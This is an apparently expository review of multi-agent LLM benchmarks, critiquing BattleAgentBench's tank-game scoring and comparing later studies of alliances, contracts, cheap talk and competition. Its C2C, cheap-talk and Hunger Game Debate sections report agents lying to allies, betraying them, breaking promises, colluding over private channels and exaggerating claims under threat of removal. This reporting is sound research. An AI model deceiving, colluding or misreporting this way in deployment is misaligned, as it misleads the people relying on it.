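Here *d* is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. A tank that starts 16 steps from the base and finishes 3 steps away has a forward distance of 13. If it finishes 18 steps away instead, its forward distance is −2.

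Two further measures help explain a bad result. Format accuracy is the share of turns in which the model's reply followed the format the program needed to read it. Movement accuracy is the share of correctly formatted turns in which the tank headed the right way. A tank that moves at random gets about half its moves right, because two of the four directions usually bring it closer to a base diagonally across the map.

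Movement accuracy is harder to interpret once other tanks are present, because a tank that steps aside to avoid a shot appears to be going the wrong way. Between stages 1 and 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.90 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.98 to 0.86. The neutral tanks may have confused the models, or the models may have dodged them sensibly.

From stage 3 onwards, the main measure is a score. An agent earns 1 point for each hit on another agent's tank or a neutral tank, and 5 for each hit on a base. When the tested model drives both tanks of a team, Wang and colleagues add the two scores. They explain this rule for the partners in stage 3, and it presumably also applies to the pairs in stages 5 and 7.

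The tested model controls only the first tank or the first team. A reference model controls the rest, and it stays fixed so that every tested model plays alongside or against the same model. Wang and colleagues chose Yi-1.5-9B, a small open model. In stage 5, for example, two copies of the tested model play against two copies of Yi. In stage 6, one copy of the tested model plays with three copies of Yi, which are its rivals and also its only possible allies.

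### Scores from 2024

The table shows the average forward distance over stages 1 and 2, followed by the average score in each later stage. The last row is for a tank that acts at random.

| Model | Distance, stages 1–2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Stage 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
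| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
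| Llama3-8B | −1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Random | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues also express the distances as a percentage of the full distance to the base. Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 79% and GPT-4o-mini 70%, while InternLM, the best of the small open models, covered 36%. Llama3-8B ended up further from the base than it started.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly the best model in every stage, and GPT-4o-mini was second overall. The order below them is much less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that models available only through a company's interface still did better in the difficult stages than the small open models, though by less than before. But two models in the first group, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4-Flash, averaged 1.6 and 1.0 over the last three stages, below the open models InternLM (2.0) and Yi (1.7).

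Among the nine weaker models, the ability to find the way to a base was also a poor predictor of points scored in a group. Mistral travelled more than twice as far as Yi in the early stages but scored almost nothing in the last three. Llama3-8B drove in the wrong direction when it was alone, yet in a group it did about as well as GLM-4-Flash. Either the later stages require different skills, or the scores at this level are mostly due to chance.

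Some of the zeros reflect the models' formatting more than how they compete, as the illegal clues in Codenames did. In stage 4, where two agents compete, Gemma and Mistral both scored 0.0. Their format accuracy there was 0.10 and 0.15, so the program could read only about 8 of Gemma's 80 replies and 12 of Mistral's.

### The rerun without messages

Two strong tank drivers could do well while ignoring each other, so a good team score doesn't show that the agents cooperated. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, a rerun with one feature removed. They repeated stages 5 to 7 with the same teams but no way for agents to send each other messages. These are the average scores over the three stages, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

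| Model | With messages | Without messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.7 | 3.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 2.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.4 | 2.7 | +1.3 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.9 | 2.5 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.9 | 1.5 | +0.7 |
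| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B all did worse without messages, and the last two fell by the same 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues write that only the first two did worse. They conclude that these two cooperated effectively and that cooperation among the other models was useless or even harmful. But if a lower score without messages indicates effective cooperation, then Llama3-8B cooperated about as well as GPT-4o-mini, even though it couldn't find its way to a base.

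More likely, a change of 0.3 means nothing. Wang and colleagues ran each stage three times for the four models they reached through a company's interface, so GPT-4o-mini played nine games with messages and nine without. Multiplying its average scores by nine gives totals of 37 points with messages and 34 without, a difference smaller than the points for one hit on a base. Llama3-8B played five games per stage, and its difference over all 15 games is 5 points, the value of one hit on a base.

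Claude's score fell more substantially, from 65 points with messages to 44 without, and it fell in all three stages. This is reasonable evidence that something about the silent games was worse for Claude, although four lucky shots at a base would account for nearly all of the difference.

The gains of the weaker models come almost entirely from stage 7. Averaging the nine models other than Claude and GPT-4o-mini gives this result:

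| Nine weaker models | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Stage 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Without messages | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

In stage 5, the doubles game, messages made no difference to these models on average. The claim that cooperation hurt them rests mostly on the last stage, where even GPT-4o-mini did better without messages, with its result rising from 2.0 to 4.0. GLM-4-Flash's result rose from 0.3 to 6.0 in the same stage, but its movement accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.61, so the gain did not come from better steering.

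The larger groups may have produced more requests than weak models could handle. Removing the channel also simplified the task, since the models no longer had to plan their cooperation. A third possibility is that the two sets of games had different numbers of tanks, which would change the scores. The conflicting descriptions of stage 7 don't make clear how many took part.

Another weakness of the rerun, which affects Claude's result too, is that it silenced the rivals along with the teammates. Yi controlled the rival tanks, and when Yi was the tested model, its score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 without messages. Claude may have lost points because it could no longer talk to its partner, or because its opponents played better without messages. Silencing only one side would help to separate these explanations.

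### One request from Claude

Wang and colleagues support their reading of the scores with the stage 7 transcript, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet controls tank 3. Its tank is at (64, 32) and faces right. Claude decides that tank 5, at (384, 0), is the greatest threat to its base. It moves right and asks tank 0 to give up their earlier target and help attack tank 5.

Claude is clearly trying to coordinate. It refers to the earlier agreement, gives a reason for changing it and tells its partner where the new target is. The transcript ends with the request, so it doesn't show whether tank 0 agreed or whether the attack succeeded.

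The plan also seems mistaken. Tanks shoot only straight ahead, and tank 5 is 32 units higher on the map, the full height of a tank. If both tanks stay at their heights, driving right will never bring tank 5 into Claude's line of fire. Claude had noticed that its previous attack did no damage and guessed that it was too far away. A team can fail even with a willing partner because its members misjudge the map, and this would look the same in the score as poor cooperation.

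### What the points reward

Agents are scored on hits but instructed to destroy the enemy base and protect their own, so an agent can score well while doing badly at its assigned task, or the reverse.

The ten neutral tanks, at 1 point each, are worth 10 points, and no model averaged more than 8.3 in any stage. Every average could in principle come from shooting neutral tanks, without hitting a rival. Wang and colleagues don't break the scores down by target, so readers can't tell how much of Claude's 8.3 came from beating other teams. The neutral targets come from the original game, in which firemark gave 200 points for destroying one and only 5 for temporarily freezing the other player. Wang and colleagues reduced the targets' value but still counted them in the score.

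A team earns no points if its base survives and loses none if the enemy hits it. A guard can earn points by hitting attackers, but only 1 per hit. Suppose Ann protects the base by blocking attackers' path, while Ben crosses the map and hits the enemy base twice. They score 10. If Ann instead leaves the base to shoot three neutral tanks, they score 13, even if they lose the base as a result. The second plan scores higher, although it is worse teamwork by the aims in the prompt.

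The results also don't show who won, which is a serious omission in a test of competition. Wang and colleagues report points for the tested model's side but not for its rivals, so a team that scored 6 may have won easily or lost to a team that scored 12.

The measures also don't record whether any agent formed or broke an alliance, although the ability to do so is the main novelty of stages 6 and 7. A model that made a clever pact can finish with the same score as one that ignored everyone. The server handles every request and every decision to keep or end cooperation, so a tester could count these directly.

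### Comparing one stage with another

Claude's scores rise from 6.3 to 7.0 to 8.3 over the last three stages, but the later stages also offer more targets, so the rise alone doesn't show that Claude did better as the relationships between the players became more complicated. A pair in stage 5 has one enemy base and two rival tanks as targets. A single player in stage 6 has three enemy bases and three rival tanks, and a pair in stage 7 has at least four rival tanks. Even the random tank improved from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, though these scores reflect so few hits that they are weak evidence on their own.

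Several things change at once between stages. From stage 5 to stage 6, the number of teams doubles, the permanent partner disappears, alliances become possible and two more enemy bases appear. The tested model also earns points from one tank instead of two. Claude scored 6.3 with two tanks in stage 5, or about 3.2 per tank, and 7.0 with one tank in stage 6. Its score per tank more than doubled, but we can't tell from the results which change was responsible. Varying one factor at a time would avoid this problem.

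In any case, there were too few games for fine comparisons. Wang and colleagues ran each stage three times for some models and five times for the others, with slightly different starting positions each time, and report no margins of error. With three games, one extra hit on a base raises the average by 1.7 points, more than the gap between GLM-4-9B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in any stage. Mistral may not have completed its five games, since its score of 2.3 in the silent version of stage 7 cannot be the average of five whole numbers.

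Cost explains some of these limits. Each turn requires a language-model call for every tank, and Wang and colleagues say they set the number of turns with this in mind. They add that longer games might raise all the models' scores. A stage 7 game with six agents needs 480 calls, so three such games with messages and three without take 2,880 calls for each model tested.

### A weak opponent

Testing every model with the same reference model is a sound idea, because it stops one tested model from meeting easier opponents than another. But Yi-1.5-9B was a poor choice of reference model. In the first two stages it moved an average of 1.9 steps closer to the base, or 10% of the way, compared with 1.2 steps for the random tank.

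Because the opponent can hardly find a base, it poses little threat, and the tested model has less need to defend itself. A high score in stage 4 may therefore show only that a model can hit targets while its rival wanders about. Claude's lead over the other models is probably real, since all of them faced the same rival, but the test doesn't show how Claude would have done against a competent one.

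The choice is an even bigger problem in stage 6, where the tested model's only potential allies are copies of Yi. These may not understand a proposal or be able to carry out their part, so a sensible agent might decide that an alliance isn't worth the effort. Its low rate of cooperation would then reflect good judgement, and it would have more reason to cooperate if its opponents were more capable.

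The table also has no human player or well-written program as an upper baseline, only the random tank as a lower one. Wang and colleagues see "enormous room for improvement" in the models' cooperation. They are probably right, but the table doesn't show whether a competent pair would score 10 or 50 in stage 7.

### Newer models and newer games

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an extension of BattleAgentBench or a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. A later version of the paper reports the same scores for the same 11 models. A 2025 survey by Zhu and colleagues lists the benchmark among tests that cover cooperation and competition together, and *MASTraceBench* (2026), a study of collaboration among agents, cites it. Neither reports new results for the tank game.

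A rerun would not be hard to start. According to the instructions Wang and colleagues published with their code, one script launches the server and the agents, and the tester sets only the model and the stage. Connecting a newer model would take a few lines of code. It would be better to correct the scoring and replace Yi first, because otherwise a current model would collect points from neutral tanks and play against almost helpless rivals.

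Researchers have instead built new games that avoid some of these flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) cite BattleAgentBench as related work but test 13 newer models in ALEM, a survival game where teams of agents explore, mine, build and fight monsters. Some tasks need several agents to act at the same time, and others need one agent to finish what another started.

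ALEM scores these joint tasks separately from ordinary tasks, each as a percentage of the maximum a team could earn. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% on ordinary tasks and 4.2% on joint ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on ordinary tasks and 17.5% on joint ones. A single total for hits, as in the tank game, would not show this difference.

Tessera and colleagues ran 10 or 20 games for each model at each difficulty level and reported 95% confidence intervals. The map and the number of opportunities for joint work stay the same at every level, so harder levels don't offer more points just by having more targets. As an upper reference point, three of the researchers played the hardest level. In a single session, they earned 22.1% of all available reward after 455 of the game's 10,000 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 15.4%.

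Their experiments with messages partly agree with Claude's 2024 result. They removed features one at a time and found that communication contributed the most to coordination. But ALEM has no rival team, so the agents never have to decide how much to tell a player who may later turn against them.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) is closer to the competitive side of the tank game. It sets two teams of five against each other on mirrored maps, has them swap starting ends, and provides three strong scripted opponents in place of a weak language model. Most of its players are programs trained specifically for the game, but a language model can also control a team through an interface. Because it has only two sides, it covers the doubles arrangement of stage 5 but not the alliances between rival teams that Wang and colleagues tried to test in stage 7.

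## Choosing who is allied with whom

A tester has to decide how players become allies. The rules can fix the teams for the whole game (as in stage 5 of the tank game), let players find their own allies (stage 6), or combine the two (stage 7). The tester also decides whether one player wins or several share the reward, whether agreements are binding, and who can hear the players talk.

| Choice | What a tester can observe | What the tester cannot learn |
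|---|---|---|
| Fixed teams | How well partners divide work and share information | Whom an agent would choose as a partner, and whether it would stay |
| Free alliances | How agents pick partners, bargain and betray | How well they work together when nobody can leave |
| Teams that can also form alliances | Whether teammates keep to one policy towards outsiders | Which relationship caused a result, unless the tester varies one at a time |
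| One winner | When an agent drops an ally | Whether cooperation made the players as a group better off |
| Shared reward | How much the players gain together | Whether an agent would help without being paid for it |
| Non-binding agreements | Whether agents keep their word | What they could achieve if they could rely on each other |
| Binding agreements | How good their deals are | Whether they would keep their word |
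| Private talk | Whether an agent tells different players different things | How it behaves when others can check its claims |
| Public talk | Whether witnesses make an agent more reliable | What it would agree to in secret |

Failures to cooperate are harder to judge when agents are free to choose their allies. An agent that withholds information from an ally may be playing well, so the tester has to know what the agent stood to gain before calling it uncooperative.

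Allowing only one winner limits every alliance, because two allies who are both close to winning cannot both win. It also fixes the average win rate, at 25% in a four-player game, however well the players cooperate. To test whether cooperation helped the whole group, researchers therefore need a reward whose total can vary, such as the catch from a shared fishery.

The difference between private and public talk matters only with three or more players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) adds a public message log to a game in which two players each decide whether to attack, and leaves the other rules alone. This isolates the effect of being able to talk, but there is no third player to overhear. With more players, some can use a private channel to gang up on the rest. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), allies in the bluffing game Liar's Bar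 routinely used a private channel to tell each other their cards.

### Temporary alliances with one winner

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose their own allies, talk privately and make non-binding deals, but only one can win. They built the game, C2C, at the University of California, Berkeley, as a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players use troops to fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins.

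Four regions in a square have only two diagonals, so there are only two possible objectives. At least two players must therefore want the same regions, and players with different objectives share no target regions. A player would usually do best to ally with someone who has the other objective, but it can't see the other players' objectives, and they may lie if asked.

Players see only the territories they control or border, their own actions, and actions taken against them, so information is worth trading. On its turn, a player adds troops and may then attack, open one private conversation of up to eight messages, and place up to two troops on another player's territory as support. Nothing enforces deals between players. The prompt calls the conversation tool "collude" and describes deals as flexible and non-binding, which may make agents more willing to break them than a neutral prompt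 would.

In one game, alliances changed quickly. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, kept using its support, and betrayed it on turn 17 to win.

O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games. For the baseline, they drew the agents at random from six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini. They then replayed the same 162 starting positions several times, each time changing one player's instructions or options. The win counts in the table were calculated from the published rates, and the last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no real effect.

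| Change to one player | Wins in 162 games | Win rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 36 | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 20 | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Keep to one partner | 27 | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Bargain aggressively | 50 | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek support | 50 | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 53 | 32.7% | 0.017 |

Making five comparisons increases the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck. A common, strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, and none of the five results meets the resulting threshold of 0.01. All five point in plausible directions, but each is worth repeating with more games.

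Removing negotiation had the largest negative effect. Only the tested player lost the ability to talk, while its three opponents kept making deals with one another, so the result shows the harm of being the one player left out. The rerun of the tank game silenced everyone, so it tested something different. If O'Neill and colleagues had silenced all four players in C2C, they would have learned little about the value of talking, because one of the four would still have won each game.

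The evidence on keeping to one partner is weaker. A drop of nine wins could easily be chance, although O'Neill and colleagues count it as support for the importance of free alliances. The change in behaviour was also small, since baseline agents opened negotiations with an average of only 1.51 different opponents per game, and the instruction reduced this to 1.20. The instruction also required the agent to return to its partner every turn "regardless of circumstances". An agent that follows this cannot respond sensibly to a betrayal, so any harm may have come from blind loyalty rather than from having too few partners. However, these agents kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% for the baseline.

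### How people played the same game

Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three agents, without knowing which models they faced. They won 41.5% of the games. From the same starting positions, baseline agents won 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%.

People were harder to bargain with than the baseline agents, reaching a deal in 73.5% of their negotiations compared with 94.0%. (O'Neill and colleagues give the human figure as 83.5% in one passage, but their introduction and detailed results both have 73.5%.) People also got better terms. They received 0.35 promises of support per deal and gave 0.06, whereas the baseline agents received 0.28 and gave 0.38, even though only one player can win the game.

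O'Neill and colleagues also describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but their figures support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 65.4% for people. Baseline agents kept 70.2%, and their difference from people could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

The three prompts that raised the win rate were based on these differences. An agent told to propose deals in its own favour still reached agreement in 95.1% of its negotiations, so its opponents mostly gave in. An agent told to seek support received 0.56 promises per deal instead of 0.29. An agent told to deceive when necessary did so in 83.0% of its negotiations, up from 21.1%, and kept fewer agreements. GPT-5.2 identified the deception by comparing the agents' messages with their private reasons, so there is no equivalent figure for people.

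Each of the three prompts changed more than one habit. Agents told only to bargain aggressively also deceived more often (30.3%) and kept fewer agreements (63.9%), so their extra wins may not have come from better bargaining alone. The gains also depended on having accommodating opponents. If all four players had received the same prompt, their average win rate could not have risen above 25%, and they might have made fewer useful deals because of the tougher bargaining.

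### Agreements that bind and agreements that do not

Game theorists call messages that cost nothing and bind nobody cheap talk. It can solve a coordination problem such as the game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4, but it does not remove a temptation to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use this version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the first number is the row player's payoff:

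| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does, and a promise to cooperate changes none of these numbers.

Models often go back on such announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. The models acted against their public announcement in 56.6% of cases, and group size made almost no difference. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make.

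Many of these breaches also hurt nobody, so a tester who counts only broken promises would treat harmless and harmful ones alike. In one of the games, volunteers earn 0 and everyone else earns 1, but all players lose 5 if nobody volunteers. If three players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can withdraw and gain a point without hurting the others. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain harmed the group.

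Tewolde and colleagues tested ways of changing the incentives themselves. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used three other games:

- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other until both charge the minimum;
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then divided equally;
- a trust game, in which one player can invest with another, who may keep the returns.

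Six models played in every combination, each with instructions to maximise its own points. In the table, players score 0 when all of them defect and 1 when all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreements | 0.07 | 0.02 |
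| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change each round, and players see what their new partner did before | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Reputation, long record | The record also covers the partner's earlier partners, and theirs | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, and know its plan in advance | 0.70 | 1.00 |
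| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract works by making defection unprofitable. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each keeps 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. Any payment above 1 point would also make cooperating the better choice.

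Mediation can achieve this without payments. The mediator might plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If both delegate, they get 2 each. A player who defects instead of delegating gets only 1, because the mediator then defects for the other player.

In a repeated game, cooperation depends on the players punishing each other for defecting. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. Two players who always cooperate can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points each. If one defects in the first round and the other never cooperates again, the defector can expect 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7 points. Cooperation is therefore in both players' interest if each expects the other to punish defection this way.

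When partners changed every round, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.32, although players could look up how each new partner had behaved. Showing them more of each partner's record lowered the score further. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they didn't reward cooperation, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In tests with free alliances, an agent that is loyal to one permanent partner may therefore be a poor ally when partners rotate, even if everyone can see who has been reliable.

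The high score for contracts measures how well the models propose, choose and accept deals, rather than how willing they are to cooperate. Once a contract has made cooperation the most profitable choice, a selfish agent cooperates too, so an agent that betrayed every ally in C2C might do very well with contracts. A high average also doesn't mean that everyone benefits equally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have earned it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, because payments between the players had moved points from one to the other.

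*CoopEval* also tests mostly pairs of agents, since only its public goods game has three players. It has no rival teams, and its two-player games have no third player whom the other two could exploit through a binding contract. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among some agents can harm others.

The form of a contract can matter as much as whether it is enforced. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board by paying with coloured chips. Each copy had too few chips of one colour, but its partner could promise to pay for later moves. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. When a program enforced contracts between the two players, their joint reward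 rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted during the game, worked less well than programmed ones. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract and 46% with one in ordinary language. The two types of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. Agents with a programmed contract kept trading for the chips they still needed, but those with an ordinary-language contract traded much less and nearly always cited the contract as a reason when they declined an offer.

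*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents broke written contracts when it suited them. Prompts that forbade this made the agents more reliable but often greatly reduced their gains.

### A rival outside the team

People often cooperate more within their group when it faces a rival group. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same effect in language models, using a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two teams of three. All six players were copies of one small open model. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting that cooperation was the right answer. Tonini and Galke ran the tournament five times under each of three conditions, with these rates of cooperation:

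| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | All five other players | Highest personal score | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Rivalry only | The three players on the other team | Highest group score | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Both | All five other players | Highest group and personal score | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined repeated play with rivalry, and they cooperated mainly with their own teammates. Rivalry alone made no real difference to Qwen3's cooperation and lowered Phi-4's. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but it also understood the game least when Tonini and Galke questioned it about the rules and its opponents.

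The design does not show that the rival team caused the increase, because the third condition also introduced a goal absent from the first, a high group score. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their group 6 points (3 + 3) if both cooperate, 5 (5 + 0) if one defects, and 2 (1 + 1) if both defect. An agent pursuing a high group score should therefore cooperate with teammates even without a rival team. In the rivalry-only condition, agents never met a teammate, so that condition cannot show whether rivalry alone increases cooperation between teammates.

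Cooperation in the first round of a match may not avoid this problem, even though the prompt hid the opponent's identity until the round was over. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of these rounds in the combined condition and in 26% under rivalry alone. In the combined condition, two of each player's five opponents are teammates, so an unknown opponent has a 40% chance of being a teammate, compared with zero under rivalry alone. Agents could have cooperated more for this reason without becoming more cooperative in general.

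### Rivals inside the discussion

Competition had a much worse effect in *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four agents, each running on a different leading model of the time, discussed a question over several rounds and saw one another's proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt called the debate a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the losing agent would be "removed from the platform". It also told the agents to put the task first.

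On difficult search questions, accuracy fell from 0.24 in an ordinary debate to 0.20 in the competitive one. This drop is small, but the evidence from open-ended tasks is stronger. Ma and colleagues checked the agents' factual claims against web searches, giving half marks for partly true ones. The average score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 in persuasive essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 in research proposals. The agents also exaggerated the merits of their own work, used more alarming language and attacked one another, especially in the open-ended tasks.

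Adding a neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced this behaviour and raised the score for factual claims in the essays to 0.36, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard questions require. A tester therefore has to measure politeness and accuracy separately.

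The debate and tournament results are compatible because the agents had different rivals. In the tournament, the rival was another team, and helping a teammate improved the group's score. In the debate, every other participant was a rival, and an agent that helped another to a better answer reduced its own chance of winning. The studies also measured different outcomes. Tonini and Galke counted cooperative moves, which can increase even when a team's answers get worse, whereas Ma and colleagues judged the quality of the agents' work and their conduct.

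The prompts also differed. Agents in the tournament were asked for a high score, while agents in the debate were threatened with removal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that such framing can affect whether agents cooperate. In two market games, agents acted selfishly when told to maximise only their profit in the current round. They tended to cooperate when the prompt described many rounds and a game that was not zero-sum. But one of the cooperative prompts also explained how lower bids would benefit everyone and advised agents to match a cooperative opponent, so the extra rounds were not the only influence.

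Neither the tournament nor the debate varied only the presence of an outside rival. A tester could do this with one task, such as a set of search questions, and four versions of the rules. Four agents would work either for a shared reward or for a prize that only one of them can win, and each reward would be tested with and without a competing group. Comparing the two shared-reward versions would show how an outside rival affects a team, and comparing the two versions without a competing group would show what happens when teammates become rivals. The prompts should all be worded equally neutrally, because if only one version included a threat of removal, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the threat from that of the reward.

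## Setting the number of agents and teams

After deciding how players become allies, a tester has to set the team size, the number of teams, and the total number of agents. If all teams are the same size, the total is the team size times the number of teams, so changing one of these numbers changes at least one other. For example, going from two pairs to four single players keeps the total at four but halves the team size and doubles the number of teams.

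### A plan with five arrangements

A small plan can still separate most of the effects. Suppose teams of language models gather apples in an orchard and may steal from one another. The tested model fills one team and a reference model fills the others. The tester runs five arrangements and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Arrangement | Agents in all | Apples for the tested team | Apples per agent |
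|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams of 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 teams of 2 | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 teams of 4 | 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 4 teams of 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 teams of 2 | 8 | 12 | 6 |

The three arrangements with two teams show the effect of team size. Larger teams gather more apples but fewer per agent, so the extra members are partly getting in each other's way. To see the effect of more rivals, the tester compares teams of the same size. With two extra rival teams, a single player gathers 1 fewer apple and a pair gathers 6 fewer, so pairs cope much worse with a crowded orchard. Comparing two teams of four with four pairs shows how much the division into teams matters when the total stays at eight agents.

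A tester who ran only the first and last arrangements would see the harvest per agent fall from 10 to 6 but could not tell whether larger teams or more rivals had caused the drop. The last four stages of the tank game come close to this plan, but the number of bases and the alliance rules also change between stages.

Several other things tend to change with the number of agents, and the tester has to hold them constant deliberately:

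- Resources: the orchard should have the same number of apples per agent, or larger groups will simply face a poorer world.
- Targets: every new rival is also someone to steal from, so the tester should fix the targets per agent or score each team by the share of the available points it won.
- Turns: each agent should get the same number. A time limit is a different rule, because larger groups spend more of it waiting for each other.
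- Tokens: the tester has to fix either the tokens per agent or the tokens for the whole team, since adding an agent changes at least one of them.

The chance of winning changes with the number of teams too, so a win rate of 40% is poor in a game between two equal teams and good in one between four. The average score can also change. In Paintbot, a game on Softmax's *Observatory* site for live competition between AI players, four entrants play as either two teams or four. With two teams, each winner gets 2 points and each loser gets −2, so equally good entrants average 0. With four teams, the winner gets 4 and each loser gets −1, so they average 0.25 without playing any better.

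If each agent takes 50 turns, one game of each of the five arrangements needs 1,300 model calls, 800 of them for the two arrangements with eight agents.

### A budget for each agent or for the team

Setting a budget per agent rather than per team can reverse a result. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three and five agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no assigned roles, and they shared a directory where they posted discoveries and failures. Each was prompted to try a different approach and to adopt another agent's only after seeing clearly better results.

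A larger team would solve more games even if its members ignored each other, because it makes more attempts. Park and colleagues therefore compared each team with the same number of independent agents and counted a game as solved if any one of them solved it. With *s* successes in *n* single-agent trials, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds is

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

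where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. In one game, single agents succeeded in about 6 of 64 trials, which gives three independent agents a 26% chance. A team of three solved it 90% of the time.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
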